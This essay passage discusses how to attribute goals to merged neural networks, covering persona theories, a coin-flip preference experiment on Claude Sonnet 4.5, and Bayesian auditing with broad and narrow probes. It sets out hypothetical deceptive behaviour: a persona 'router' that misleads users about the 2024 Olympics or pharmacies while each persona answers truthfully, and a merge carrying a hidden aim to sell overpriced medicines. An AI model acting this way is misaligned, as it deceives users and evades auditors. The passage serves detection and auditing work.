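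Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour its personas explain. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, the network has no goals and only runs the simulated character, much as an operating system runs a program. In between, a simple "router" that chooses which persona to portray could pursue a goal that no persona has. For example, if developers trained a model to answer questions knowledgeably but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, the model might normally portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever someone mentions those Olympics, so that the system misleads users although neither character lies.

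A merged network could conceivably acquire a switch like this by accident. For example, whenever someone asked for medicine, it might portray a persona that knows nothing about discount pharmacies. It would then recommend expensive products, and the persona could truthfully deny wanting to overcharge. Questioning the Assistant about its aims would therefore not be enough to check the attribution.

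One of their experiments suggests a further test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user is about to flip a coin, with heads leading to a probability problem, one of the model's favourite tasks, and tails to a seriously harmful task. Asked to continue the user's message instead of replying to it, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference appeared across many versions of the message, while the model before post-training typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have affected other text the network writes. For a merge of opposed shopping agents, heads could mean buying the cheapest item and tails the most expensive. A strong bias would be evidence of which parent's preference had survived.

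The persona view is of little use for merges of other kinds of network. The merged walking robots have no characters to portray, and reinforcement learning can train a network to play chess and Go expertly starting from random weights.

### Purpose without a past

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI researcher Abram Demski defends attributing purpose to Swampman, the accidental replica with no relevant past. Demski distinguishes things that are historically optimised, meaning that a process in their past optimised them, from things that are structurally optimised, meaning that treating them as optimised for some purpose predicts their features well. Just as we can explain a chess grandmaster's moves by a desire to win, we can explain Swampman's thoughts as optimised to match the world, regardless of how he came to exist.

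The drawback of the structural view is that accidents can have meaning. In a large enough universe, drifting gas will at some point spell out "1+1=2", and on this view the pattern means something. Demski sees reasonable arguments for both views and treats the question as a choice.

For merges, this drawback seems minor. An investigator cannot retest the gas, which disperses a moment later, but can run a merge again on new tasks, where a chance resemblance to purposeful behaviour is likely to break down. The benefit is considerable, because a merge, its copies and a jointly trained network with identical weights all count as having the same goals in the same surroundings.

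Without the training history, though, an investigator has fewer ways to choose between goals that fit the same evidence, as with the coding model whose tests were usually correct.

### Using history as evidence

Someone who accepts a present-state account can still use the training records as evidence. For example, the merged network's purchases might fit both "pay the lowest price" and "pay the lowest price before delivery charges". If the records show that A's reward ignored delivery charges, the second goal becomes more likely. This also gives a reason to test the network next with cheaper goods whose delivery charge exceeds the saving.

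Records matter even more when the tests are weak. Suppose a developer merges A with a public adapter, C, whose training data recommend one company's overpriced medicines. Experience with similar merges suggests a 50% chance that this narrow harmful aim survived. An auditor then runs a broad probe made up of ordinary shopping requests. Merging usually weakens broad effects before the trained harm, so the probe comes back clean 90% of the time even if the aim survived. If the aim didn't survive, the probe always comes back clean. After a clean result, the probability that the aim survived is:

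(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 47%

Suppose 100 out of 200 such merges still have the aim. The broad probe gives a clean result for 90 of these and for all of the other 100, so 90 of the 190 merges with clean results still have the aim.

A narrow probe is much more informative. Suppose the auditor asks for medicines in words like those in C's training data, and this probe misses a surviving aim only 20% of the time. If the two probes' errors are independent, 18 of the 90 remaining harmful merges pass, along with the 100 harmless ones. The probability that a merge passing both probes is harmful falls to 18/118, or about 15%. Reaching that level with broad probes alone would take about 16 clean results if their errors were independent. They would probably take more, because every broad probe could miss an aim confined to medicines for the same reason.

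C's training record provided the reason to start at 50% and the wording of the narrow probe. Without it, an auditor might have started at 1%, lowered that to 0.9% after a clean result on the broad probe, and never asked about medicines.

### A form for the verdict

A verdict on a merged network's goals is easier to check and correct if it includes the account used, the known training histories, the behaviour tested, the level of confidence, and what would change the verdict. The table gives an example for a hypothetical equal merge of A and C with no further training. The two possible goals need separate entries because the evidence for them differs.

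The choice of account affects how an investigator words the verdict more than which tests they run. On Butlin's account, C had no goal to pass on, because it learned by imitating examples. An investigator who accepts that account would describe the second column as a harmful disposition, but would still need to run the same probes.

| Entry | Goal of paying low prices | Goal of selling one company's medicines |
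|---|---|---|
| Account used | Dennett's, with history as evidence | Dennett's, with history as evidence |
| Histories known | A learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward that ignored delivery charges; the base model's pretraining data are unpublished | C learned by imitating recommendations of one company's medicines; its maker's purpose is unknown |
| Behaviour tested | 600 purchases in unfamiliar shops, all with free delivery; the merge made 80% of the savings it was capable of, and avoided "discounts" that a shop added to the bill | One broad probe and one narrow probe, both clean; no test with A's circuits blocked |
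| Confidence | 90% that it has the goal; 60% that the goal ignores delivery charges | 15% that it has the goal |
| What would change it | Choosing expensive goods when it can identify equally good cheap ones; for the detail about delivery, its choices when delivery costs more than the saving | Recommending the company's medicines when A's circuits are blocked, or relearning to do so faster than a control merge without C; clean results on more varied medical requests would lower the figure |
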